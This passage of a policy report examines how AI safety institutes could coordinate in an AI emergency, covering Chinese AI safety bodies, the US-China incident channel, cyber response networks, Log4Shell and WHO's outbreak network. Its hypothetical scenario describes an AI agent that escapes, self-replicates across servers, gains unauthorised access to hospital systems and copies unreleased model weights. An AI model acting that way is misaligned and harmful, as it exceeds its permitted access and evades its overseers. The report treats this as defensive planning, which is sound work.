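Intelligence agencies already have a partial remedy. They sometimes add a "tear line" to a report and put below it a version that omits the secret source and can be shared more widely. In the hospital case, that version could name the model and list the commands the agent was using and the defences that had stopped it. UK AISI could send it to all nine partners in the network within minutes. The Japanese institute could start testing the model, and Kenyan hospitals could block the commands, without either learning how the NSA had found the commands.

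## Technical cooperation with Chinese AI safety bodies in a crisis

China does not belong to the network, Five Eyes or NATO. A British warning to all nine partner institutes would therefore not reach China, whose companies make many of the most capable downloadable models. China has started planning for AI emergencies at home. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it is unclear who would answer a message on that channel.

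### China's experts and the ministries above them

The Chinese body that most resembles an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, it is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance, backed it. Some members have close ties to the state, including CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, and CCID, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry.

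| Chinese body | What it could offer in a crisis | Difficulty for a foreign institute |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (CnAISDA member) | Experience of testing models; published thresholds for dangerous capabilities | No authority to negotiate |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (CnAISDA member) | Experience of testing models | On a US trade blacklist since 2025 |
| CAICT (CnAISDA member) | Tested 15 code-writing models in 2025 and rated two high risk | No authority to negotiate |
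| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research on AI safety; contacts with foreign researchers | No authority to negotiate |
| CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | Experience of cyber incidents; helped write China's AI safety framework | Wrote that framework under the internet regulator's guidance |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Power over public AI services | Also controls online speech |
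| Ministry of Public Security | Power to investigate cybercrime | A police and security ministry |

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which no single body has both the specialists to test a model and the authority to give orders. The foreign ministry usually represents China in AI talks, but it lacks technical staff and the rank to direct other ministries. The United States has a similar gap, because US CAISI tests models but cannot stop a release. If US CAISI called the Shanghai AI Laboratory about a dangerous agent, the two teams might agree on a diagnosis within hours, but both would then have to persuade someone else to shut down the servers.

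China is further along in its domestic planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cyber security standards, issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI. The committee sorted incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do before, during and after an emergency. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

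Zhang and colleagues think China's preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. Its current rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results. A foreign institute investigating an agent built on a DeepSeek model would want to see those results early.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

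In November 2023, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University, and officials first met in Geneva the following May. The dialogue did not continue under the next American president. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch in the talks between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, while the Asia Society argues that neither side sent institutions with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington treated the talks as a way to manage risk, while Beijing treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship.

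In 2026 the governments tried again.

| Date in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing summit | No statement about a dialogue at first | A new government dialogue on AI |
| 20 September, New York talks | The US proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security | Candid and constructive talks, with AI among the subjects |
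| 26 September, after the Washington summit | A dialogue, meeting next by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue, meeting next in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19–20 November, during and after the Shenzhen talks | Agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | A call from Xi for closer coordination on AI security risks and for human control of AI |

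The September statements, quoted together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel and what each side would tell the other. TC260's four severity levels could be a useful starting point if American officials were willing to work from a Chinese document.

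Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, leads the American side. In a speech on 10 November, he said the channel would carry alerts about serious incidents and that the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would bring the talks close to the AI institutes' work. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

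The Shenzhen meeting nine days later added little about the channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC about the understanding on military decisions afterwards. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither that understanding nor the channel. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held the separate November session that both governments had planned.

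If the channel runs through the offices that handle the negotiations, an alert might go to Bessent's Treasury Department in Washington and to the office of He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade talks, in Beijing. The Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's staff is small. An alert sent to the wrong office could easily go unread overnight. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for more than a day even though it had reached the right agency.

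There is no public report that either country has used the channel. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December would have been a reasonable occasion to use it, since Chinese banks and companies also depend on internet encryption. Xinhua's report on the companies' statement, *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026), covers their warning to the US government but not whether American officials had alerted China. They may have done so privately, or they may have decided that a mathematical discovery did not count as an incident.

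### Contacts through other governments and researchers

Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and China signed the summit's declaration on AI risks. The EU and China discussed AI in their digital dialogue that September. In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together researchers from American AI companies, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to agree on priorities for safety research. Singapore may be the best placed of the three to pass messages between the network and China, because its institute belongs to the network and its government has hosted both American and Chinese researchers. It is unclear whether Singapore's institute, UK AISI or the EU's AI Office has regular working contact with any Chinese testing team.

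The Asia Society says US officials, including those from US CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even when both attended the same international meetings. Researchers have had more contact. Yao and other senior Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including a September 2024 call for governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. A semi-official US-China dialogue, which includes both officials and outside experts, held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026 with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

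The most relevant recent product of these contacts is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge helped lead. It reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in exchanging risk information across borders and in running exercises, and recommended joint incident reporting and response. The report does not represent any government's position, but its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, companies that a foreign institute might need to reach during an incident in China.

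### What each side could safely send

Whether one country can safely share information with another depends largely on whether the recipient could use it to attack someone. By that standard, much of the information defenders need first is fairly safe to share.

| Information | Use to the recipient | Main danger | Suitable to send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | Starts looking for the agent | Reveals that a defence failed | Usually |
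| Server addresses, account names and file fingerprints | Finds copies of the agent | May reveal how the sender found it | Yes, with secret sources removed |
| Containment advice | Cuts the agent off | May point to an unfixed flaw | Yes, in general terms |
| Extracts from the agent's records | Works out what it is trying to do | May contain victims' data or working attacks | Case by case |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Runs the model | The sender can never take it back | No |
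| Dangerous test sets | Repeats an evaluation | May help someone build a weapon | No |
| Unfixed software weaknesses | Protects its own systems | Can attack others before a fix exists | No |

A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but nobody can rebuild a file from its hash alone. An American team could therefore help a Chinese one recognise a harmful program by sharing its hash instead of the program itself. But changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, so an agent that rewrites its own code would soon escape detection. Patterns of behaviour, such as the order in which the agent tries its commands, are harder to describe but should stay useful for longer.

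Unfixed flaws are the most tempting exception, because a defender who knows about one can protect a hospital immediately. But since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report new flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a fix exists. American officials would have to assume that Chinese intelligence might see anything they sent. Chinese officials have similar reasons for suspicion, because the NSA reportedly kept quiet about the flaw that WannaCry later exploited.

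For longer-term technical exchanges, the Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss than hacking, because neither the United States nor China wants other countries or terrorists to acquire biological or nuclear weapons. Hacking is harder because American officials accuse China of breaking into critical infrastructure. The three agent incidents of mid-2026 all involved unauthorised access to other people's systems, or attempts at it, so the two governments would find it hardest to discuss the kind of AI emergency that governments have already experienced.

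### One agent on servers in both countries

Suppose the agent from the hospital case runs on 100 rented servers in Virginia and 100 in Guangdong, using a Chinese model that anyone can download. Each copy starts one new copy every six hours. American officials shut down all the Virginia copies at noon, but China does not act until noon the next day. By then the 100 copies in Guangdong have become 1,600, and some of the new ones may be back in Virginia. If both countries had acted at the first noon and each had missed 5% of its copies, ten would have survived and grown to 160 by then. These numbers are invented, but they show why it could be worth waiting an hour or two for a joint shutdown.

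To arrange a shutdown, Washington could send Beijing the Guangdong server addresses, the hash of the agent's main file, the names of the accounts paying for the servers and a proposed time. It should also ask Beijing to save the agent's records before switching anything off. In winter, noon in Washington is 1 a.m. in Beijing, so Beijing would need someone on duty overnight who could quickly reach the internet regulator or the police.

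Chinese officials might suspect that an American alert is a trick to make them disconnect harmless servers. They could check by looking for a file with the matching hash on one of the listed machines, which would be better evidence than any assurance from Washington. American officials could test a Chinese alert in the same way.

The two countries could also split some of the analysis. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and US CAISI could each download the model and test it on their own machines, so neither would have to send the other any weights. They could use the same public version of Inspect. If CAISI found that the agent stopped when it lost access to its payment account, it could tell the Chinese side in one sentence. It would need legal advice before sending anything more detailed, especially to a blacklisted body such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. US export controls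 generally do not cover published information, but publishing the findings would also inform whoever was running the agent.

The case becomes much harder if the agent has copied the weights of an unreleased American model to Guangdong. Telling Beijing which servers to search would then also tell it where to get the model. Washington might prefer to ask the cloud company directly, or to say nothing and try to disable the servers itself, which Beijing could see as an American cyberattack. Officials would be wise to discuss this case in advance, because notice of an incident, normally among the safest things to share, could be one of the most dangerous here.

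### Whether China should join the network

The network's members do not appear to have published a common position on Chinese membership or observer status. The American attitude is the easiest to infer, because US CAISI's stated aim of countering "authoritarian influence" through the network is hard to reconcile with admitting China. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

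China may not want to join either. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, a position its spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated two days after the September agreement (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Beijing could see observer status in a group founded by the United States and its partners as a subordinate role.

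Supporters of Chinese participation can point out that an escaped agent will not stay within allied countries. Companies around the world run Chinese models on their own servers, and the people who know those models best work in China. Institutes that have never spoken are also likely to waste the first hours of a crisis working out whom to call and whether to believe them. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese centre for security studies, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for sustained communication, and some outside researchers have proposed a rapid response network that would include China.

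The objections to cooperation are also serious. Each government regards the other's models as potential weapons. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in September as cyber security risks to the country's infrastructure. American officials also worry that Chinese companies copy the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. When Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. Export controls remain in dispute. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks, although China has wanted to reopen the issue.

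Full Chinese membership would probably do the network more harm than good at present. It could slow decisions or push sensitive discussions into smaller groups. The United States has already withheld models from Britain and would share even less if Chinese officials were present. If the United States left, the network would lose its closest link to the companies that make the most capable models.

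Observer status for selected work looks more reasonable. The members already publish their agreed testing practices, so they would risk little by discussing them with the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT. A shared definition of a serious incident would be even more useful, and the network could negotiate one without giving anyone access to a model.

In an emergency, a working contact matters more than a seat at meetings. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis. Journalists have compared the new channel between them to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, whose operators sent test messages every hour. The two governments could start with a much less demanding test, such as a monthly alert about an invented agent, and measure how long someone with technical knowledge takes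 to reply.

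## How computer emergency teams help one another across borders

Cyberattack responders have exchanged warnings across borders for decades, while the US and Chinese governments are only starting to do so about AI. Most countries have a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which warns local organisations about new threats and helps them deal with break-ins. These teams work together through several overlapping networks that offer different kinds of help.

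| Network | Trigger | Who may ask | Who pays | What is sent | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Any security problem | Any member team | Each team covers its own costs | Information and advice | Unknown |
| EU CSIRTs Network | An incident or flaw affecting several countries | EU countries' teams and the EU institutions' own team | Members; the EU pays for shared tools | Warnings, technical data, joint reports | Unknown in total; 30 days on alert over Log4Shell |
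| EU-CyCLONe | A large-scale incident or crisis | EU countries' crisis managers | Members; the EU provides a secretariat | A shared assessment for decision-makers | Unknown |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | A significant or large-scale incident | EU countries, EU bodies and some associated countries | The EU, €36 million over three years | Private incident responders | One incident in 2025 |
| Cyber rapid response teams | A request for help or for a security check | Participating countries, EU missions and partner countries | Probably the countries that send experts | 8 to 12 experts with their tools | At least six activations, 2022–2024 |
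| 24/7 police network | A criminal investigation involving computers or electronic evidence | Countries in the Budapest Convention | Each country covers its own costs | Technical advice and preserved data | Unknown |

### A worldwide forum and its traffic lights

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) dates from 1990. In 2026 it had more than 837 member teams from companies, governments and universities in 115 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK. A team that traces an attack to servers abroad can use the forum to find the right colleagues and ask for their help. FIRST cannot order anyone to help, so the response depends on goodwill. Chris Gibson, FIRST's chief executive, argues that organisations recover fastest when they have "trusted networks already in place".

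FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass on a message.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
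| CLEAR | Anyone |

In the hypothetical hospital case, a British team could send its Japanese counterpart the addresses of the agent's servers and label them GREEN. The Japanese team could then forward them to hospital security staff without asking the British team, because the label is a form of originator control that gives permission in advance.

The labels are a convention with no legal force, and they do not override a developer's contract or a government's secrecy rules. A team that ignores a label will probably receive less information next time. FIRST published optional examples in 2026 showing how the labels work in different situations, and the AI institutes could adopt them without negotiating anything new.

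### Two European networks, for technicians and for crisis managers

The EU has added more formal arrangements. Its CSIRTs Network connects the national teams with CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. EU-CyCLONe connects the national officials who manage cyber crises and turn technical findings into advice for ministers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides the secretariat for both networks and keeps information moving around the clock.

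ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes the two networks' first joint exercise, held online in 2025. ENISA also concluded that the secretariat needed reinforcement, and suggested seconding experts from national bodies and training other ENISA staff to help during busy periods and escalations. Even an established network can therefore be short of staff when demand surges.

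In January 2026 the European Commission proposed giving ENISA a stronger operational role in both networks, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026), a review of cyber incidents. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger warn in the same review that many attacks stay below the EU's threshold for a "large-scale" incident but together seriously strain the system. An AI agent that did a little damage in each of a hundred organisations could also stay below that threshold.

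### Responders on contract and teams on loan

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private security companies that ENISA has hired in advance. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that requests come from national crisis authorities and CSIRTs, or from CERT-EU on behalf of the EU's institutions. The European Commission lists health among the sectors covered, but a hospital cannot call the companies directly. If nobody needs the responders, countries can use the prepaid time for preparation, such as testing their defences.

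Most of the work so far has been preparation. In 2025 ENISA delivered 145 services under the Reserve and an older support programme, and 129 of them were preparatory, including 75 penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). ENISA helped respond to four incidents, only one of them under the Reserve. The Reserve became fully operational at the start of 2026, and in June a large EU exercise tested its activation procedure for the first time, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*.

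Countries outside the EU can join too. The Council of the EU approved Ukraine's access on 15 June 2026, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Moldova already had it. ENISA has found the Reserve hard to staff. The agency has only four permanent posts for this work and fills most of the others with temporary staff, who leave more often and take time to replace.

Europe's cyber rapid response teams are a closer model for how the AI institutes might lend staff. Lithuania coordinates them under PESCO, an EU framework for joint defence projects. When the teams were first activated, in February 2022, EDA's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation* (2022) described a typical team as 8 to 12 experts from six countries. Twelve countries now take part, according to PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security*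 (2025). The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence says the experts' own countries delegate them. Those countries presumably keep paying them.

That first request came from Ukraine, days before Russia's full-scale invasion. PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security* (2024) states that a team was ready to deploy in less than 24 hours, but not that it travelled. Since then the teams have mostly done planned work. Their largest mission took two teams from eight countries to Moldova in October 2024 for an election and a referendum. LRT (2024) reports that they looked for weaknesses in government services and monitored the voting period at the request of Moldova's cyber security service. An AI institute could lend staff in the same way before a partner's election or major summit, which would be much easier than sending them overnight because the date is known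 in advance.

### Police who can preserve evidence

Article 35 of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires each member country to have a contact point that other countries' investigators can reach at any hour. According to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025), 81 countries had a contact point by November 2025, and some had several. Of all the contact points, 68 were in the police and only three were in cyber security bodies.

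A contact point can give technical advice and have electronic data preserved, as Eurojust's *24/7 points of contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* explains. British police investigating the hospital agent could ask their American colleagues to have a cloud company keep its record of who had rented the servers. They would normally need a further legal request to obtain the record, but the company would not delete it in the meantime.

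The Council of Europe's 24/7 network is for criminal investigations, so countries might not be able to use it if an AI agent had strayed from an innocent task and nobody had committed a crime. Police could probably still open an investigation while the cause was unknown. Membership is a bigger gap, because *24/7 Network* lists Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Kenya, Korea or Singapore.

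### Log4Shell, day by day

In December 2021 these networks had to deal with Log4Shell, one of the worst software flaws ever found, which American analysts gave the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw was in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing and that developers have built into thousands of products. A feature added in 2013 let Log4j treat certain text as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it. An attacker only had to get that text into the record, for example by typing it into a website's search box.

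Most of the dates below come from the official American review, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Those for the EU network come from ENISA's *Log4j vulnerability*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November, 07:51 UTC | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j |
| 29 November | Apache begins reviewing a fix, in public view |
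| 1 December | Earliest known use of the flaw, apparently someone testing the engineer's example |
| 9 December, 14:06 UTC | The engineer warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat; attacks begin |
| Friday 10 December | Apache releases a fix; American and German agencies warn the public |
| 11 December | The Dutch cyber centre has a public list of affected software online |
| Monday 13 December | The EU's CSIRTs Network holds its first call and goes on alert; the American cyber agency CISA publishes its own list |
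| 14 December | Apache has to issue a second update because researchers have found another flaw |
| 15 December | EU bodies issue a joint statement |
| 17 December | CISA orders US civilian agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks |
| 18 December | A third update |
| 22 December | Agencies from the Five Eyes countries publish joint advice |
| 28 December | A fourth update |
| 12 January 2022 | The CSIRTs Network returns to normal working |

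The most useful thing the teams shared was probably the Dutch list. Organisations often did not know which of their programs contained Log4j, and the list helped them find out. NCSC-NL's *Install updates to address serious vulnerability in Apache Log4j* (2021) warned that the list was "by no means complete", and the Dutch centre invited anyone to add to it. The page now credits 273 contributors. By Monday evening, NCSC Ireland (2021) was sending Irish organisations to the list in an alert labelled as public under the Traffic Light Protocol. Other members of the CSIRTs Network helped to update the list.

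The Dutch centre put the list online over the weekend, before the network's first joint call. Its staff did not need Apache's permission or a meeting to publish it. In the United States, companies gave CISA 17 analyses of the threat days before publishing them.

The teams duplicated some work. German, American and Swiss agencies had each issued a warning by Sunday, and CISA started a second list on Monday with help from the Dutch centre. Some repetition was useful, since people tend to trust their own country's agency and want advice in their own language. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the amount of information overwhelmed defenders, who struggled to tell which advice was authoritative. The Five Eyes agencies' joint advice could have helped, but it came 12 days after the first fix, by which time Apache had issued three updates.

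Apache had no list of Log4j's users and could not warn them directly. The Board found nobody who had located Log4j by searching a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, though in theory organisations could have done so. So many security researchers scanned the internet for vulnerable systems that many organisations could not tell them from attackers. Apache had also worked on the fix in public, which may have revealed the flaw before most users could protect themselves.

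Alibaba told China's industry ministry about the flaw only on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache. The media reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for reporting late. The Board could not confirm the reason, but it also feared that such punishments would discourage researchers from warning foreign developers first.

One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaw, roughly the work of 16 people for a year. Foreign specialists could have done little of this work because it required knowledge of the department's systems. The Board found that the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. By July 2022 it had not learned of any significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts expected. It is hard to know how much the networks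 of emergency teams helped, partly because victims did not have to report attacks.

### How an AI emergency would differ

CSIRTs can help one another quickly because much of what they share is useful to everyone. A firewall in Nairobi can block a malicious server's address as soon as a team in The Hague sends it, but a finding about an AI model may be useless to a partner without access to that model. This is less of a problem when anyone can download the model than when it runs only on its developer's servers.

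| | Log4Shell | Model on its developer's servers | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check a finding? | Anyone | People to whom the developer gives access | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Who can fix the problem? | Apache wrote the fix, but each user had to install it | The developer, for all users at once | Each user, for their own copy |
| Who knows the users? | Nobody | The developer, for the most part | Nobody |
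| What can others do without a fix? | Block the attack's traffic or switch systems off | Block an agent's traffic or cut off its accounts | The same |

Dependence on one company can be an advantage. A developer that runs its own model could withdraw it or add a safeguard within hours, while the Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. But if the developer is slow or disputes the finding, nobody else can make that change. A downloadable model is more like Log4j, and any institute with enough computing power could help study it.

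In the hospital case, the CSIRTs could share and block the agent's server addresses before anyone had access to the model. Like NATO's responders, they would still need the institutes to test the model.

Severity scores would be harder for the AI institutes to copy, because they have no agreed scale. Analysts everywhere use the same scale for software flaws, so every team could see from Log4Shell's score of 10 that it was urgent. The Board also pointed out that even an accurate score does not show an organisation how much damage a flaw could do to its own work.

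An AI version of the Cybersecurity Reserve would have fewer groups to choose from. ENISA can hire from a large industry, but only a few outside groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, have much experience testing frontier models, and many of them work with the developers whose models they would have to investigate. The EU's rule on unused time is still worth copying. An institute could reserve 50 days of an evaluator's time for emergencies and, if none occurred, use them to check its test systems.

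Trust may take the longest to build. Twenty-four EU countries contributed to ENISA's joint assessments of cyber threats in 2025, up from 11 the year before, although their teams had already been working together for years. The AI institutes have only been a network since November 2024.

### Join the cyber networks or copy them

Joining FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, would give the institutes contacts in far more countries than they have now. Five Eyes and NATO leave out several members of the AI network, but FIRST is worldwide and includes companies as well as governments. It scheduled a November 2026 meeting in Busan for Asia-Pacific teams, hosted by Korea's national team. Joining would also give the institutes closer ties to the teams that victims of an AI agent are likely to call first.

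Joining would also take less staff time. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people working 35 hours each, before holidays and illness. That would be a fifth of the staff of a 25-person institute. An on-call rota would need less staff time, but it would still be simpler for a national CSIRT that already answers calls at night to keep the phone numbers of a few AI specialists.

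Most AI safety institutes could not join the CSIRTs Network, which is for EU countries' teams and CERT-EU. Even the EU's AI Office would need a special arrangement. FIRST admits incident response and security teams, so it might accept an institute's own security team but not its model testers. The testers could start by meeting responders at FIRST's free event in Amsterdam in March 2027, which will cover attacks on AI models and how to investigate them.

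The case for a separate network is that some AI emergencies have little to do with computer security. If an institute found that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, a CSIRT would have nobody to judge the finding, and telling hundreds of security teams about it would be reckless. The institutes also need to share material that CSIRTs rarely handle, such as test transcripts, prompts and model settings. In a large network, they could lose those details among thousands of messages like the ones that overwhelmed defenders during Log4Shell.

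The institutes would probably do best to join the existing cyber networks for warnings and set up a similar network of their own for analysis. Each institute could give its national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) a phone number that someone answers at night. When sharing information with one another, the institutes could use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels show how widely information may be shared. They could ask developers in advance which label applies to each kind of finding.

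They could also copy the CSIRTs Network's alert mode. During Log4Shell, its members met four times, surveyed the situation in their countries twice, and stood down after 30 days, having seen no large-scale or cross-border incidents. Ten institutes could manage this with their present staff if they agreed beforehand who could declare an alert and who could end it.

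## The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network as a model

During emergencies, health agencies lend one another specialists, often through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN). The World Health Organization (WHO) and 60 institutions founded it on 28 April 2000. According to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026), GOARN now has more than 390 member institutions, including public health agencies, technical organisations and charities. Salmon and Effler (2025), in *Twenty-four years of response*, count 3,635 experts who went to 184 operations in 118 countries and territories by the end of 2024.

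Those experts spent about 121,000 days on missions, an average of 33 days each. Over almost 25 years, that means only 13 people were away at any one time on average, though the number rose sharply during big epidemics. The AI institutes could not match GOARN's membership, but ten governments could perhaps lend a handful of people.

### From an alert to a mission report

A GOARN mission begins when WHO, a government or another health organisation reports a suspected outbreak or disaster. The affected country assesses the situation with WHO and decides whether it needs outside specialists, and GOARN helps only if the country requests it.

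WHO then circulates a request for assistance that describes the emergency, the skills required and the likely length of the mission. A named contact at each partner institution looks for suitable staff and offers them through an online platform, and WHO chooses among the offers. Before leaving, each chosen expert has a medical check-up, signs a contract and completes online training, including two security courses.

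In the field, the expert joins a WHO team. According to CDC, the American public health agency, GOARN identifies who will lead each response when it starts and coordinates all the partners' work. Missions typically last four to six weeks. Afterwards the expert writes a report for the incident manager to approve. The health ministry, WHO and the other partners can normally read it.

It is unclear how long an expert usually takes to arrive after a request. The medical check-up and training alone could take up the first day of an AI emergency, so the institutes would have to complete such steps in advance.

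### Who pays and who gives the orders

WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018) sets out standard terms, so partners do not have to negotiate each mission from scratch. The amounts it lists may have changed since.

| Matter | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | Home institution |
| Usual health and accident insurance | Home institution |
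| Economy flights and other required travel | WHO |
| Hotel, food and local transport | WHO, through a daily allowance |
| Emergency medical insurance | WHO, up to $50,000 per event, including up to $10,000 for evacuation |
| Leadership of the response | The affected country's health ministry |
| Supervision of the expert | WHO's representative or team leader |
| Permission to publish | WHO, including its managers in the affected country |

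The expert signs a consultant's contract for a nominal one dollar. This brings them under WHO's insurance and the United Nations' security system without WHO paying a second salary. The insurance costs WHO $1.30 a day, or about $45 for a five-week mission.

The insurance protects the expert, but it is less clear who would compensate other people if the expert harmed them. That would be a serious question for an AI institute lending someone to run dangerous agents. The rules on command are clearer. During a mission, experts must put the procedures of the office they join above those of their own employer. A British tester working in Canberra on similar terms would take orders from the Australian team and could not send the team's findings to London without permission.

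Salmon and Effler add that the home institution should arrange for someone else to do the expert's usual work. A large public health agency can probably do that, but an AI institute with 25 staff may have only one person with the skills its partner wants.

### The duty to notify

The legal basis for international outbreak response is the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country. WHO's members adopted the current version in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event after learning of it. If the event may be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

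The Regulations also cover governments that don't report an outbreak. WHO can use reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO may share the information with other countries when the risk is serious enough. The Director-General can declare an international emergency and issue recommendations. But WHO cannot fine a country that breaks the rules or force it to accept a foreign team.

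The members of the AI network have no similar obligation. If the same time limits had applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would have had to warn its partners by about 18 September 2026, because Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Australia's own AI institute didn't hear the news until a day after that deadline. The duty would not have shortened the much longer delay at OpenAI, because the Regulations bind only governments, not companies.

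Governments also cannot report what nobody has noticed. In 2026 a rare form of Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo before doctors recognised it. WHO (2026) calls this a four-week detection gap, although it dates the first known patient's symptoms to 25 April and the laboratory result to 14 May, 19 days later. The symptoms resembled those of other diseases, and GeneXpert, a widely used testing system, cannot detect this virus. An AI institute that relied on one test suite could miss an unfamiliar problem in the same way.

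GOARN's founders set up its pool of partners seven years before the duty to notify under the current Regulations took effect, so the AI institutes would not have to wait for a treaty to create a similar pool.

### Thirteen laboratories and one virus

The best precedent for dividing up an urgent analysis comes from the 2003 SARS outbreak. SARS, a severe lung disease, had appeared in southern China in November 2002. International health regulations at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and China did not give WHO an official report until 11 February 2003. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, before anyone knew the cause.

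On 17 March 2003 WHO brought together 11 laboratories in nine countries to look for the cause of SARS. The group later grew to 13 laboratories in ten countries, including China, the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and several European countries. Their scientists spoke by telephone every day and used a secure website to share microscope images, genetic sequences and testing methods.

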